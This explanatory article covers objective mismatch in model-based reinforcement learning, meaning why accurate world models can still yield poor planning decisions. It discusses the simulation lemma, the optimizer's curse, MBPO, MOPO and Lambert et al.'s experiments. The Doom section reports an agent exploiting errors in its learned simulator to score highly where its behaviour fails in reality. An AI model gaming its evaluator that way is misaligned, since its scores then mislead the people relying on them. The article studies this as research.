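# Why accurate predictive world models can still produce poor decisions

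## World models, planning, and when accuracy is enough

A world model predicts the next state, observation or reward from the current situation and an action. Engineers build world models for robots, game-playing programs and language-model agents so that these systems can try an action in simulation before taking it in the world. A separate procedure, the planner, searches over actions inside the model and picks the one that looks best. Better predictions often do not lead to better choices, although developers assume they will and mostly train and test the model on predictive fidelity, meaning how closely its predictions match what happens. The field calls this problem objective mismatch, because the model is trained to predict accurately but used to obtain reward. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*,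 found 46 papers proposing remedies.

*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a broad and a narrow sense of "world model". The broad sense covers anything that generates plausible futures, including video generators. Planners need world models in the narrow sense, which covers only models that predict the consequences of an agent's actions.

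### The agent's problem in symbols

The standard description of the setting is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent in state s takes an action a and receives a reward R(s, a), and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward received now.

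A policy π is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Its value function V^π(s) is the total discounted reward to expect from state s when the agent follows π. The value of a state equals the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands next, and for the best possible policy this gives the Bellman update:

V(s) ← max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

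The sum runs over all possible next states. Starting from any guess for V and applying the update again and again, one arrives at the optimal values, and the best action in each state is the one that attains the maximum. An agent in an unfamiliar environment does not have P. It has a learned substitute, P̂, and errors in P̂ reach the agent's choices through that sum. (Two models that always produce the same sum are interchangeable here, however differently they predict, a property called value equivalence.)

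Robots rarely observe the full state, so *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses a partially observable version, in which the policy and the model both take the history of observations and actions as input. The reasoning below also applies to that version.

### Training a model and planning with it

World models are trained on recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the model's parameters to maximise the sum of log P̂(s′ | s, a) over the recordings. This heavily penalises a model for giving a low probability to something that happened. If the model outputs a single predicted state instead of probabilities, engineers minimise the squared distance between the prediction and the recorded outcome. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based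 Reinforcement Learning*, note that maximising likelihood is the same as minimising the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the predicted distribution is from the true one. For linear models, this reduces to linear regression. Neither the likelihood nor the squared distance includes a term for how the agent will use the predictions.

Engineers often use the finished model for model-predictive control. The planner generates candidate action sequences, runs each one through the model for a fixed number of steps, and scores the predicted results by summed reward or by distance to a goal. The agent carries out only the first action of the best sequence and observes the result, and then the planner starts over. As Zhu points out, this replanning limits the harm from prediction errors. Alternatively, engineers treat the model as a simulator and train a policy inside it by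 trial and error. Both methods favor whatever scores highest according to the model, so they favor actions the model overrates as strongly as actions that really are that good.

### Accurate on which cases, about which variables

An accuracy figure is an average over cases and variables that somebody chose. In an invented example, a delivery agent has to reach the far side of a river. The reward is +10 for crossing an intact bridge and +5 for taking a detour, but the bridge is out, and driving onto it gives a reward of −100. The test set has 1,000 transitions, and 10 of them involve this bridge.

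Model A is wrong in only 10 of 1,000 cases, which makes it 99% accurate, but in those 10 it predicts that an unsafe bridge is safe to cross. The planner compares the predicted reward of +10 for crossing with +5 for the detour and sends the agent across, where it gets −100. Model B is right about the bridge but wrong about the weather in 200 cases, which makes it 80% accurate. The weather affects neither route, so when the bridge is unsafe the agent takes the detour and gets +5. Regret is the reward lost by acting on the model instead of choosing the best available action. When the bridge is unsafe, regret is 105 for Model A and zero for Model B. If an engineer corrected 190 of Model B's weather errors, both models would be 99% accurate, but their regrets would stay the same.

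Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) argue in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that maximum likelihood improves a model's average accuracy over visited states, whereas an agent's performance depends on the worst exploitable error along the paths its optimiser finds. A model with 99% average accuracy can still fail on one crucial transition, which the optimiser may then visit repeatedly.

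The choice of variables matters just as much. Dann and colleagues imagine a room with a television showing static. A model that ignores the static predicts the room badly, yet it gives every policy its correct value. Zhu describes the opposite extreme in models that predict their own compressed representation of the scene. If the compression turns every observation into the same constant, the model predicts the next representation perfectly but is useless for choosing actions.

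Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, measured how different prediction errors affect planning in a small grid world where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Of the twelve numbers that describe the state, six matter to the task (the positions of the agent and key, whether the agent carries the key, and whether the door is open) and six are distractions. The researchers added controlled noise to a perfect simulator's predictions. One model had noise only on the distractions, while a second had less noise there and some on the relevant numbers. Their total errors were nearly equal, at 0.151 and 0.152, but the agent reached the goal in 97% of episodes when planning with the first model and 37% with the second. Across 55 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with error on the relevant numbers.

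Part of this result follows from the design. The planner used only the relevant numbers to score a predicted state, so noise on the distractions could not have hurt it. The 60-point drop at equal total error is more informative. Relevance also depended on the task rather than the world. When Wang and colleagues changed the task so that a previously irrelevant colour bit determined which goal counted, the ranking of models reversed.

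### What the simulation lemma guarantees

There is nevertheless a solid argument for accuracy. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far a model's errors can distort the value of a policy. It measures error by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event (0 if they are identical, 1 if they do not overlap). Suppose that rewards are known and that, for every state and every action, the model's distribution over next states is within total variation ε of the truth. Then for any policy

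| V̂^π(s) − V^π(s) | ≤ γ · ε · Vmax / (1 − γ)

where V̂^π is the policy's value inside the model and Vmax is the largest possible value, the maximum reward divided by 1 − γ. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives the lemma in this form, except that it uses the L1 distance, which is twice the total variation. The reasoning is short. At each step the model misplaces at most ε of the probability, a misplaced landing distorts the value by at most Vmax, and adding up the discounted steps contributes the factor 1/(1 − γ).

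Acting on the model loses at most twice that amount. The model may underestimate the value of the best policy by the full bound and overestimate the value of a worse policy by the same amount. The planner may then choose the worse policy, but only if the true gap between the two is no larger than the combined errors.

So perfect accuracy everywhere guarantees perfect choices, and the guarantee weakens gradually as errors grow, at a rate that depends on the horizon. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the value error is at most 0.9 out of a possible 10, which is a useful bound. With γ = 0.99 and the same ε, it is at most 99 out of a possible 100, and doubling it gives a bound on the loss of 198, which is more than the maximum possible loss of 100. To guarantee a loss of no more than 5 at this horizon, ε would have to be about 0.00025.

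Some of that weakness comes from the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, observe that the classic derivation adds another ε of misplaced probability at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 1. They instead track the overlap between the real and predicted distributions, which is still at least (1 − ε)^t after t steps. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, their bound on the value error is about 49.7. This bound cannot be improved, because a two-state world attains it. In that world, the agent stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step, but the model predicts a 1% chance at each step of slipping into a state with no reward. Doubled, the bound allows a loss of about 99.5 out of 100. Even the best version of the lemma therefore guarantees almost nothing over long horizons when the model's error is 1%.

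### A uniform bound and an average score

The lemma's ε must bound the model's error in every state and for every action, so Model A's 99% accuracy does not imply that ε = 0.01. At the bridge, Model A gives probability 1 to the wrong outcome, which makes its total variation there 1 and ε 1 for the whole model. If the state includes the weather, ε is 1 for Model B too. The lemma therefore does not distinguish the harmful model from the harmless one. It gives a sufficient condition for good decisions, but few learned models could meet it.

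Some versions use an average error, but they average over different cases from those in a test set. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) averages the error over the states and actions that the policy visits inside the model. A policy that drives over the imaginary bridge on every trip encounters the bridge error every time, regardless of how often bridges appeared in the test data.

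Ross and Bagnell bound a policy's regret by multiplying the model's average error on the training data by a mismatch factor, the largest ratio between how often a policy meets a case and how often the data contained it. The bound uses one such factor for the planner's policy and another for the policy it is compared with. If a case makes up 1% of the data and 20% of the agent's own experience, the ratio is 20. If the agent meets a case that the data never contained, the ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Ross and Bagnell expect large ratios to be common, because where data are scarce the model may predict much better outcomes than the agent would get, and the planner then chooses actions that lead there. They propose alternating between fitting the model and collecting new data, half of it by running the current policy.

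One could also keep the new policy close to the one that gathered the data. Wei and colleagues discuss a version of the lemma that adds a penalty for the distance between the two policies, but they note as a drawback that people usually build these systems to improve on the old policy quickly.

Even in states the agent visits, some prediction errors don't affect which action it chooses. The regret bound in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) uses the model's error in predicted utility for each action, minus the average error over the available actions. Overestimating the utility of every action by the same amount doesn't change how the actions rank.

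### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

In open-loop evaluation, the evaluator gives the model a recorded history and compares its forecast with what followed. In closed-loop evaluation, an agent acts on the model's predictions and the evaluator scores the result. Yu and colleagues use "closed-loop" for a policy that acts on histories the model generated, so each error becomes part of the next input. They report that many models look strong in open-loop tests but degrade sharply in closed-loop ones.

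Regret can also be measured without a full closed-loop run, given a trusted simulator. In *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026), the experimenters drew 300 candidate action sequences for each pair of start and goal, let the model pick the best after five predicted steps, and compared its pick with the candidate that did best in the simulator. Models with similar one-step errors had substantially different regret. (This kind of regret counts only mistakes of ranking; a good sequence missing from the 300 does not show up.)

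Prediction can become more accurate while planning becomes less successful. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained models on recordings of an agent crossing between two rooms, then tested them on a new route through the same rooms. Prediction error was lower on the new route than on the original task. Planning success was also lower for the models that worked from images, but it held steady for predictors that received the true position.

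### What usually follows, and what follows from a choice

A model can accurately predict all the recorded data and still mislead a planner, because that accuracy only requires observational prediction, which concerns what usually follows when an agent is seen to take an action. A planner needs interventional prediction, which concerns what follows if the agent takes the action because the planner selected it. Causal theorists write this with a "do" operator, as in P(outcome | do(action)), to show that the action is set from outside, regardless of the circumstances that would normally have prompted it.

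*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with an example about bears. An agent that visits the forest meets a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal probability. The reward is 1 for hugging the teddy, −0.5 for hugging the grizzly, 0 for running away and 0.6 for staying at home. The agent's model predicts reward from the sequence of actions and leaves out which bear appeared. In the recorded data, the agent mostly hugged teddies and ran from grizzlies, so "visit the forest, then hug" has an average reward close to 1, and the model correctly learns this. Because that prediction is higher than 0.6, the planner sends the agent into the forest. But an agent that decides in advance to hug earns an average of only 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25, and even one that looks at the bear first can expect only 0.5.

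The problem is that the model omits a confounder, the type of bear, which influenced both the recorded action and the reward. More recordings of the same behaviour would not help, since the model already fits that behaviour. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same failure in agents built from several language-model components, where hidden factors can affect both the choice of action and its result.

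Training on expert recordings can cause problems even without a hidden factor. If the expert nearly always does the same thing in a given state, a model can predict the next state well while ignoring its action input. Nam and colleagues tested for this by keeping the state fixed and changing the action. In a task where an agent pushes a block, their model's predictions changed less in the regions where the expert's behaviour was most uniform. They caution that low sensitivity to the action does not prove a prediction wrong. However, the same model did poorly when the new task was to steer around the block.

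According to Yu and colleagues, recorded data are enough when they contain whatever information the recorded agent acted on and cover the actions the planner will want to compare. Fully instrumented simulators and many tabletop robot set-ups can meet the first condition, and there observational and interventional predictions coincide. Models trained on videos of people generally do not qualify, because the videos do not record the actions and another model has to guess them. In such cases, somebody has to return the system to the same situation, try the alternative actions and observe the results.

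## An agent that exploited errors in its own learned simulator

In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to play a level of the video game Doom entirely inside a world model, which they had fitted to recordings of 10,000 episodes of random play. In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing. This relied on errors in the model, so it didn't help in the real game.

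### The Doom experiment

The system has three parts, V, M and C. V is a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each video frame into 64 numbers. M is a recurrent network that takes the current compressed frame, the action and its memory of earlier steps, and outputs a probability distribution over the next compressed frame and a prediction of whether the agent dies. C, the policy, is a single linear layer that turns the compressed frame and M's memory into an action. It has 1,088 parameters, while M has about 1.7 million. An evolutionary algorithm tries many settings of C's parameters and builds on the ones that score best.

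In the level, monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs and the agent has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to a maximum of 2,100 (about a minute). An agent solves the level if it averages more than 750 over 100 consecutive games. M learned to simulate the agent's movement, stop it at the walls and track several fireballs at once, but it could not keep the number of monsters correct.

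In some simulated episodes, C moved so that no monster ever fired. When a fireball did start to form, C could make it vanish by moving in a particular way. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that M only approximates the game, so it sometimes generates sequences that the game's rules forbid. They add that C can find these sequences more easily because it receives M's memory as an input, which is similar to giving a player access to the game engine's internal state.

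Their countermeasure was to make the simulator noisier. M's output combines several bell curves, which lets it represent distinct outcomes such as a monster firing or holding back. A temperature setting controls how randomly the simulator draws from them. At low temperatures it almost always takes the likeliest outcome, and above 1 it produces unlikely outcomes more often than M learned to expect. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then tested it over 100 episodes of the real game (± gives the standard deviation):

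| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random moves | – | 210 ± 108 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fire, whatever the agent does. Almost any policy gets close to the maximum score, so training doesn't teach the controller, C, to dodge. In the real game, C did slightly worse than random moves. This failure is cruder than the fireball trick because the simulator is wrong for every policy, so the agent needs no special behaviour to benefit.

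At a temperature of 1.00 the monsters did fire, but the simulator score was still about a third higher than the real one. Raising the temperature to 1.15 lowered the simulator score and raised the real score. This is probably because a trick for suppressing fireballs needs M's memory to respond predictably to a particular series of moves, and random jumps disrupt it, while dodging still works when fireballs move erratically. At 1.30 the simulator was so difficult that C learned less, although C's results varied less from game to game.

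The best player therefore came from a simulator that was deliberately less realistic than the one M had learned. However, Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best setting only by running the controllers in the real game.

### Why the best-looking action tends to disappoint

Researchers call this problem model exploitation. *RENEW* (2026), which proposes repairing it with preferences, defines it as a policy finding transitions the model misestimates and using them to earn high returns that do not carry over to the real environment. A planner only has to take the maximum over estimates that contain errors for this to happen, so the agent does not have to be clever.

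Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analysed the same effect in human decision-making. Suppose that n actions all have a true value of 0, and that the model's estimate of each is off by an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The planner picks the action with the highest estimate. That estimate is below some number v only if all n estimates are, which has probability Φ(v)^n, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, shows, differentiating this gives the density of the highest estimate, and its mean is

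E[highest estimate] = ∫ v · n · Φ(v)^(n−1) · φ(v) dv

where φ is the normal density. The result is 0.85 for three actions, 1.54 for ten and about 2.5 for a hundred. Since every action is really worth 0, the chosen one looks better than it is by exactly that much.

Choosing the action with the highest predicted value creates the bias, even though the average error for every action in this example is zero. A small average error therefore doesn't prevent it. A more accurate model does reduce the bias, which shrinks in proportion as the standard deviation of the errors falls. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the predicted value of the action chosen from a hundred is about 1.25 too high. The bias is also smaller when the true values are far apart or when the errors tend to rise and fall together.

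In the general case, the chosen action's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best action, and its true value is no higher. The planner therefore overestimates the chosen action by at least as much as it overestimates the best one. If the estimates are unbiased, the overestimate for the best action averages zero, so the overestimate for the chosen action averages zero or more.

An action can fall short of its predicted value (disappointment) without being worse than the alternatives (regret). If all actions are equally good, no choice leads to regret. If their true values differ, searching more widely can still improve the real result, provided the model's errors are similar in size everywhere. The serious harm comes when the model is much more wrong about some actions than others, as is usual where training data are scarce.

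An invented example shows how more search can lead to worse decisions. A planner has 1,000 possible plans. The model predicts the rewards of 999 of them exactly, and those rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 10. It predicts a reward of 20 for the last plan, but the actual reward is −80. The model's average error is only 0.1. If the planner checks 10 plans at random, it has a 1% chance of finding the bad one, and its average reward is about 8.2. If it checks 100, the chance rises to 10% and the average reward falls to about 0.9. If it checks all 1,000, it always picks the bad plan and gets −80. The error that matters is the model's error on the search distribution, meaning the cases the planner checks.

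*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a model as exploitable if some policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. If the agent may use any policy, including ones that change over time, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or gives them all the same value. A wrong ranking may do little harm, because the two policies may be almost equally good. The paper therefore also defines a weaker version that ignores small differences, and uses Lobel and Parr's bound to calculate a planning horizon within which the model is safe in this weaker sense.

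Smith and Winkler propose adjusting each estimate towards a prior expectation, adjusting less reliable estimates more, and then choosing the option with the highest result. This removes the bias if the decision-maker has the right probabilities, but Ben-Haim asks where those probabilities would come from. Designers of learned simulators have a similar difficulty, because they need to know where the model is wrong.

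### Keeping simulated runs short

One response is to keep simulations short so that errors have less time to build up. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner et al., 2019) introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which takes this approach. The agent acts in the real environment and stores the resulting transitions. MBPO trains an ensemble of neural networks on them, then simulates the current policy for a few steps from randomly chosen stored states. It updates the policy on the simulated steps, and the agent then collects more real data.

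On a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to match what soft actor-critic (SAC), a leading method without a world model, achieved in 3 million. Janner and colleagues varied the length of the simulated runs on a one-legged hopping robot. The best schedule lengthened the runs from 1 step to 15 during training, but a fixed length of 1 step kept much of the benefit. The model was still accurate enough for 200-step runs, but these produced worse policies than shorter runs did. At 500 steps, the model was too inaccurate for effective learning. With short runs, the model's predicted returns closely matched the real returns on this robot. On other tasks, the model tended to underestimate the real returns, whereas exploitation would lead it to overestimate them.

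The theory supports short runs less strongly than the experiments do. Taken literally, Janner and colleagues' first bound for these runs implies that the best length is zero, which means not using the model at all. They could justify a positive length only after measuring how quickly model error grew as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data.

The method also takes a lot of computation, with 20 to 40 policy updates for every real step. *Maximum Entropy Model Rollouts* (2020) reports that this is 2.5 to 5 times as many updates as SAC uses.

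Later tests cast doubt on how widely MBPO works. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) ran it with unchanged settings on fifteen tasks from another benchmark, the DeepMind Control Suite, and it failed to improve the policy on six of them. MBPO without simulated data is just SAC, so the simulated data must be responsible. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025) found that the failure still occurred with runs of a single step, where errors cannot accumulate. Simple changes fixed the failure in one representative task.

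Short horizons seem to work better when the agent also replans at every step. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only a small gap between predicted and actual returns in a task where the agent swings up a two-link pendulum, and suggests that the short horizon and replanning were probably the reason. This comparison covered one task and thirty test episodes.

### Penalising uncertainty

In offline learning, the agent has a fixed set of recordings and cannot collect more, so it never discovers that a promising plan fails. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, made the agent pay for relying on doubtful predictions. Their method replaces the predicted reward r̂ with

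r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

where u estimates the model's uncertainty and λ sets the size of the penalty. Each network in an ensemble predicts a spread of outcomes, and u is the largest of these spreads. If u were a true upper limit on the model's error and λ were large enough, no policy's penalised return in the model could exceed its real return. A policy could then never look better than it was.

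MOPO beat plain MBPO on eleven of twelve datasets of simulated robot movement. It scored about 37 on average, compared with 24 for MBPO, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert. MBPO did better only on a dataset that mixed expert and weaker behaviour, where it scored 56 and MOPO scored 24.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their u comes with no guarantee, so in practice a developer has to tune λ. Their method also did worse on recordings with little variety. A heavy penalty can make the agent reject a good action because it is unfamiliar. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two slot machines, only one of which appears in the recordings. If the penalty is large enough, the agent always plays the familiar machine, however good the other is.

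Agents can fail even when their model has no errors. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaced the learned models with the true dynamics, which removed both the errors and the penalties. Existing penalty methods then failed completely on most environments.

Ni and colleagues' analysis suggests why. An agent that learns from a simulated run adds the predicted rewards to an estimated value for the state where the run stops. At γ = 0.99, that estimate has a weight of 95% after 5 steps but 5% after 300. Short runs therefore limit the effect of model errors but rely heavily on the value estimate, which can be far too high.

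The NEUBAY algorithm drops the penalty and lets runs continue until the predictions of its 100 models differ more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. Runs commonly last 64 to 512 steps. On a later version of the robot datasets, NEUBAY averaged 80.1, compared with 70.3 for MOPO and 83.6 for VIPO, the best of the newer conservative methods. When a stricter cut-off shortened the runs, NEUBAY's average fell to 22.5 and its value estimates became far too high.

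Penalties still help in some cases. Adding a strong penalty to NEUBAY reduced its average score from 80.1 to 57.4, but on one hopping dataset a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. In maze tasks, NEUBAY scored 28.8, while the best conservative method that uses a model scored 64.9. These comparisons probably make all the methods look better than they are, because researchers usually tune them by testing policies in the real environment, which an offline agent could not do. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty to train policies for real robots.

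### Training the model and the policy together

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, instead gave the model and the policy a single objective. They trained a classifier to tell real transitions from simulated ones. If C is the classifier's probability that a transition is real, the policy receives

log r(s, a) + log [ C / (1 − C) ]

in place of the ordinary reward r. When the classifier cannot tell the difference, C is 0.5 and the second term is zero. When it gives a transition only a 1% chance of being real, the policy loses about 4.6. The model, for its part, learns to produce transitions that fool the classifier and lead to high reward. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the shared objective never exceeds the logarithm of the policy's real expected return, so a policy that scores well on it must also do well in reality.

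The test used a grid world and a model too coarse to represent the walls properly. Without the classifier term, the agent tried to walk through a wall and never reached the goal. Adding the term made the agent avoid places where the model was unreliable, and it reached the goal.

The proof assumes a perfect classifier, and a trained network will not be perfect. The model also learns optimistic dynamics. In one simulated task, a puck slid towards the robot's gripper before the gripper had touched it. When Eysenbach and colleagues moved to larger robot tasks with fresh data collection, the classifier term hurt performance because it discouraged the agent from exploring where the model needed more data. They removed the term from the policy's reward and kept only the new way of training the model. That version beat MBPO on all four manipulation tasks they tried, but those results cannot show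 whether adding the classifier term to the policy's reward works at that scale.

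## An experiment with thousands of learned control models

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named the problem that Eysenbach and colleagues set out to solve a year later by giving the model and the policy a single objective. The researchers trained 3,400 world models for two simulated control tasks and compared each model's predictive accuracy with the reward a planner earned by using it. The two were loosely related at best, and on some test data hardly related at all. The researchers also altered a good model so that it predicted as well as before but led to much worse control.

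### Two separate optimisations

Objective mismatch arises because engineers optimise the model, with parameters θ, separately from the actions:

Training: maximise over θ the sum of log p_θ(s′ | s, a) over the recorded transitions

Control: maximise over the next T actions the expected sum of r(s, a), as the model predicts it

The first line contains no reward. The second affects θ only indirectly, because the agent's actions determine which transitions it records next. (Lambert and colleagues set that feedback aside to keep their analysis simple.)

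The experiment used PETS, a method that Kurtland Chua and colleagues published in 2018. PETS trains an ensemble of neural networks on the agent's own attempts and plans with the cross-entropy method. In the cartpole task, the agent controls a pole hinged to a moving cart. Before each action, the planner draws 400 action sequences of 25 steps and runs them through the model. It then keeps the best 40 and draws new sequences that resemble them, for five rounds in total. For half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the planner uses 500 sequences of 30 steps.

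Lambert and colleagues used probabilistic networks, which output a mean and a spread for the next state, and deterministic networks, which output a single next state. They used each type individually and in ensembles of five.

### How closely reward followed likelihood

Lambert and colleagues compared 1,000 cartpole models and 2,400 half-cheetah models on three kinds of test data. Expert data came from controllers that earned nearly the highest possible reward. On-policy data came from PETS trials that had solved the task. The third kind covered the whole range of states and actions, with an even grid for cartpole and random samples for half-cheetah, which has too many dimensions for a grid. For each model they averaged the reward over ten trials, then calculated its correlation with log-likelihood across all models:

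| Test data | Cartpole | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| On-policy | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Whole range | −0.06 | 0.19 |

In cartpole, the correlation is highest on expert data and disappears on the grid. This makes sense because a successful controller keeps the system close to the states in the expert data, so prediction errors there affect its choices. The grid also contains combinations of position, speed and action that the agent never encounters. Lambert and colleagues attribute the lower likelihoods on the grid to PETS not having trained its models on most of these cases. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that an agent may also act in ways that never expose an inaccurate model's errors.

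Half-cheetah does not fit this pattern, since its lowest correlation was on expert data. The models fell into two clusters on that data, so a single correlation coefficient describes it poorly. Lambert and colleagues link the clusters to an unrecoverable kind of failure in the early trials.

Some of the weakness in these correlations is harmless. In a separate cartpole run, reward reached its maximum of about 180 well before the model's likelihood stopped improving. Once reward is at its maximum, a better model cannot raise it, which lowers the correlation without making decisions worse.

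The
 way the researchers grouped the test data also affected the correlation. A single outlier can dominate the score of a small random batch, so they tried scoring the models on unbroken stretches of a trajectory. For half-cheetah, this raised the on-policy correlation from 0.49 (reported as 0.46 in the main results) to 0.63. Part of the gain came from using larger batches, which raised the correlation to 0.54 even when the data was sampled randomly. For cartpole, the correlation rose only from 0.34 to 0.36.

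### Reward peaked before prediction did

Engineers usually stop training when the error on held-out data, the validation loss, reaches its minimum. To test this rule, Lambert and colleagues trained 50 cartpole models of each type on the grid data and ran the controller again after every epoch (one pass through the training data). With probabilistic networks, reward rose to a high level and then fell, but validation loss was still slowly improving at epoch 500, so the usual rule would have selected a model trained past the peak in reward. Deterministic networks never reached full performance.

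The same experiment suggests a better stopping rule. The models' error on on-policy data began to rise before the reward fell, so an engineer tracking it could have stopped in time, at least in this simple task.

### Lowering reward without lowering likelihood

For a more direct test, Lambert and colleagues searched for a model that predicted well and controlled badly. They started with one probabilistic cartpole network from the last trial of a PETS run. A planner using it earned a reward of 176, and its log-likelihood on held-out on-policy data was 4.827. (The figure can be positive because the network outputs probability densities, which can exceed 1.)

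They then changed only the network's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, using CMA-ES, an evolutionary search method that Ha and Schmidhuber also used to train their Doom controller. CMA-ES doesn't require calculating how reward changes with each parameter, which would be hard to do through a planner. The search favored parameter settings that earned the planner little reward, and heavily penalized settings that lowered the likelihood.

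The search reduced the reward to 98 over five trials, while the likelihood rose slightly. Lambert and colleagues compared the two models' plans along an expert trajectory. The plans looked similar except for a peak around step 25, so a small change in the model's predictions changed the control signal at one important moment.

This proves that a model can match a good model's likelihood and still control badly. The exact numbers are less certain. The search used the held-out data to apply its penalty, so the small gain in likelihood might not carry over to new data. It also favoured settings that did badly in a handful of trials, some of which may have done so by chance.

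The experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces such models, because it used CMA-ES to search for them. Ordinary PETS training did produce some half-cheetah models with similar likelihoods but very different rewards. Lambert and colleagues looked at the actions these models led to and found no clear reason for the difference in rewards.

The problem appeared in some ordinary training runs of a later experiment but not in others. For *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) trained a world model on 872 episodes in which people piloted a simulated lunar lander. They saved the model every five epochs and ran a cross-entropy planner with each saved version. In one run, the smoothed average return peaked at 153 around epoch 310 and collapsed after epoch 380, although validation loss kept improving. In other runs with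 the same data and configuration, the return improved throughout. The researchers screened 108 statistics that an engineer could calculate without running the planner in the game, and none reliably predicted the collapse. They also withdrew their earlier claim to have found one.

### Weighting the data near a good trajectory

Lambert and colleagues proposed giving more weight to transitions that matter for the task. They multiplied the training loss for each transition by

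ω = c · e^(−d*)

where d* is the distance from that transition to the nearest of 200 points on an expert trajectory, and c is a constant. A transition on the trajectory has a weight of 1, and the weight falls towards 0 at the edge of the grid.

The cartpole tests of this weighting used training sets of 10 to 2,500 transitions, drawn from regions ranging from a narrow band around the trajectory to nearly the whole space. Weighting improved reward when the training set was small, but results varied more with larger sets. Training only on points very close to the trajectory hurt performance, because the planner's random sampling pushes the system slightly off course and the model then has to predict states it has not learned.

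The method is circular, since it needs the optimal trajectory that the agent is supposed to find. Lambert and colleagues call it impractical when that trajectory is unknown, and suggest that future methods could estimate the trajectory and the weights together. They also considered weighting transitions by reward, which needs no expert. In many tasks, however, this would make the model accurate near the goal and neglect the route to it. (Value-aware losses instead weight errors by their effect on estimated value.)

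### What control engineers already knew

Lambert and colleagues trace likelihood training to system identification, the branch of control engineering that builds models from measurements. In their account, engineers design test movements that cover the full range of states and actions, fit one model to the results, and use it for any task. This works if data are plentiful and the model is accurate everywhere. But a reinforcement learning agent tries to use little data, and most of that data comes from its attempts at one task.

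Their cartpole models were trained using PETS, with the goal at the centre of the track. When the researchers moved the goal, the planner still did well with goals near the centre but did worse with goals further out, where the models had few training examples. Fitting a model to one task can therefore make it less useful for another.

Control engineers had moved beyond this simple picture of system identification. A subfield called identification for control studies which model errors matter for control. One of its methods is closed-loop identification, in which engineers record data while a controller is already running the system. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) reports that this generally leads to better control than open-loop identification, because the model is more precise at the frequencies that matter most for designing the controller.

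Engineers can also change how they measure error. *The Bayesian Separation Principle for Data-driven Control* (2024) notes that a model that repeats the last measurement may predict well one step ahead but very badly over long horizons. Engineers can instead simulate a whole run from the recorded inputs and compare the result with the measured outputs. According to *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025), this may better reflect how a model behaves in control, but it makes fitting harder when the model must also satisfy constraints such as stability.

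Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Smart Predict-Then-Control*, adjust a fitted model according to the control actions it leads to. On a simulated quadrotor flying in wind, the model with the lowest prediction error gave a root-mean-square tracking error of 0.199 m. Their best version had a squared prediction error about 70% higher but reduced the tracking error to 0.060 m. But they also gave their versions an estimate of the coming wind, which the standard controller did not have, so the change of objective may explain only part of the gain. A third method, which added a control penalty to the prediction loss, had higher prediction and tracking errors than the standard one.

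### An earlier test with models that were too simple

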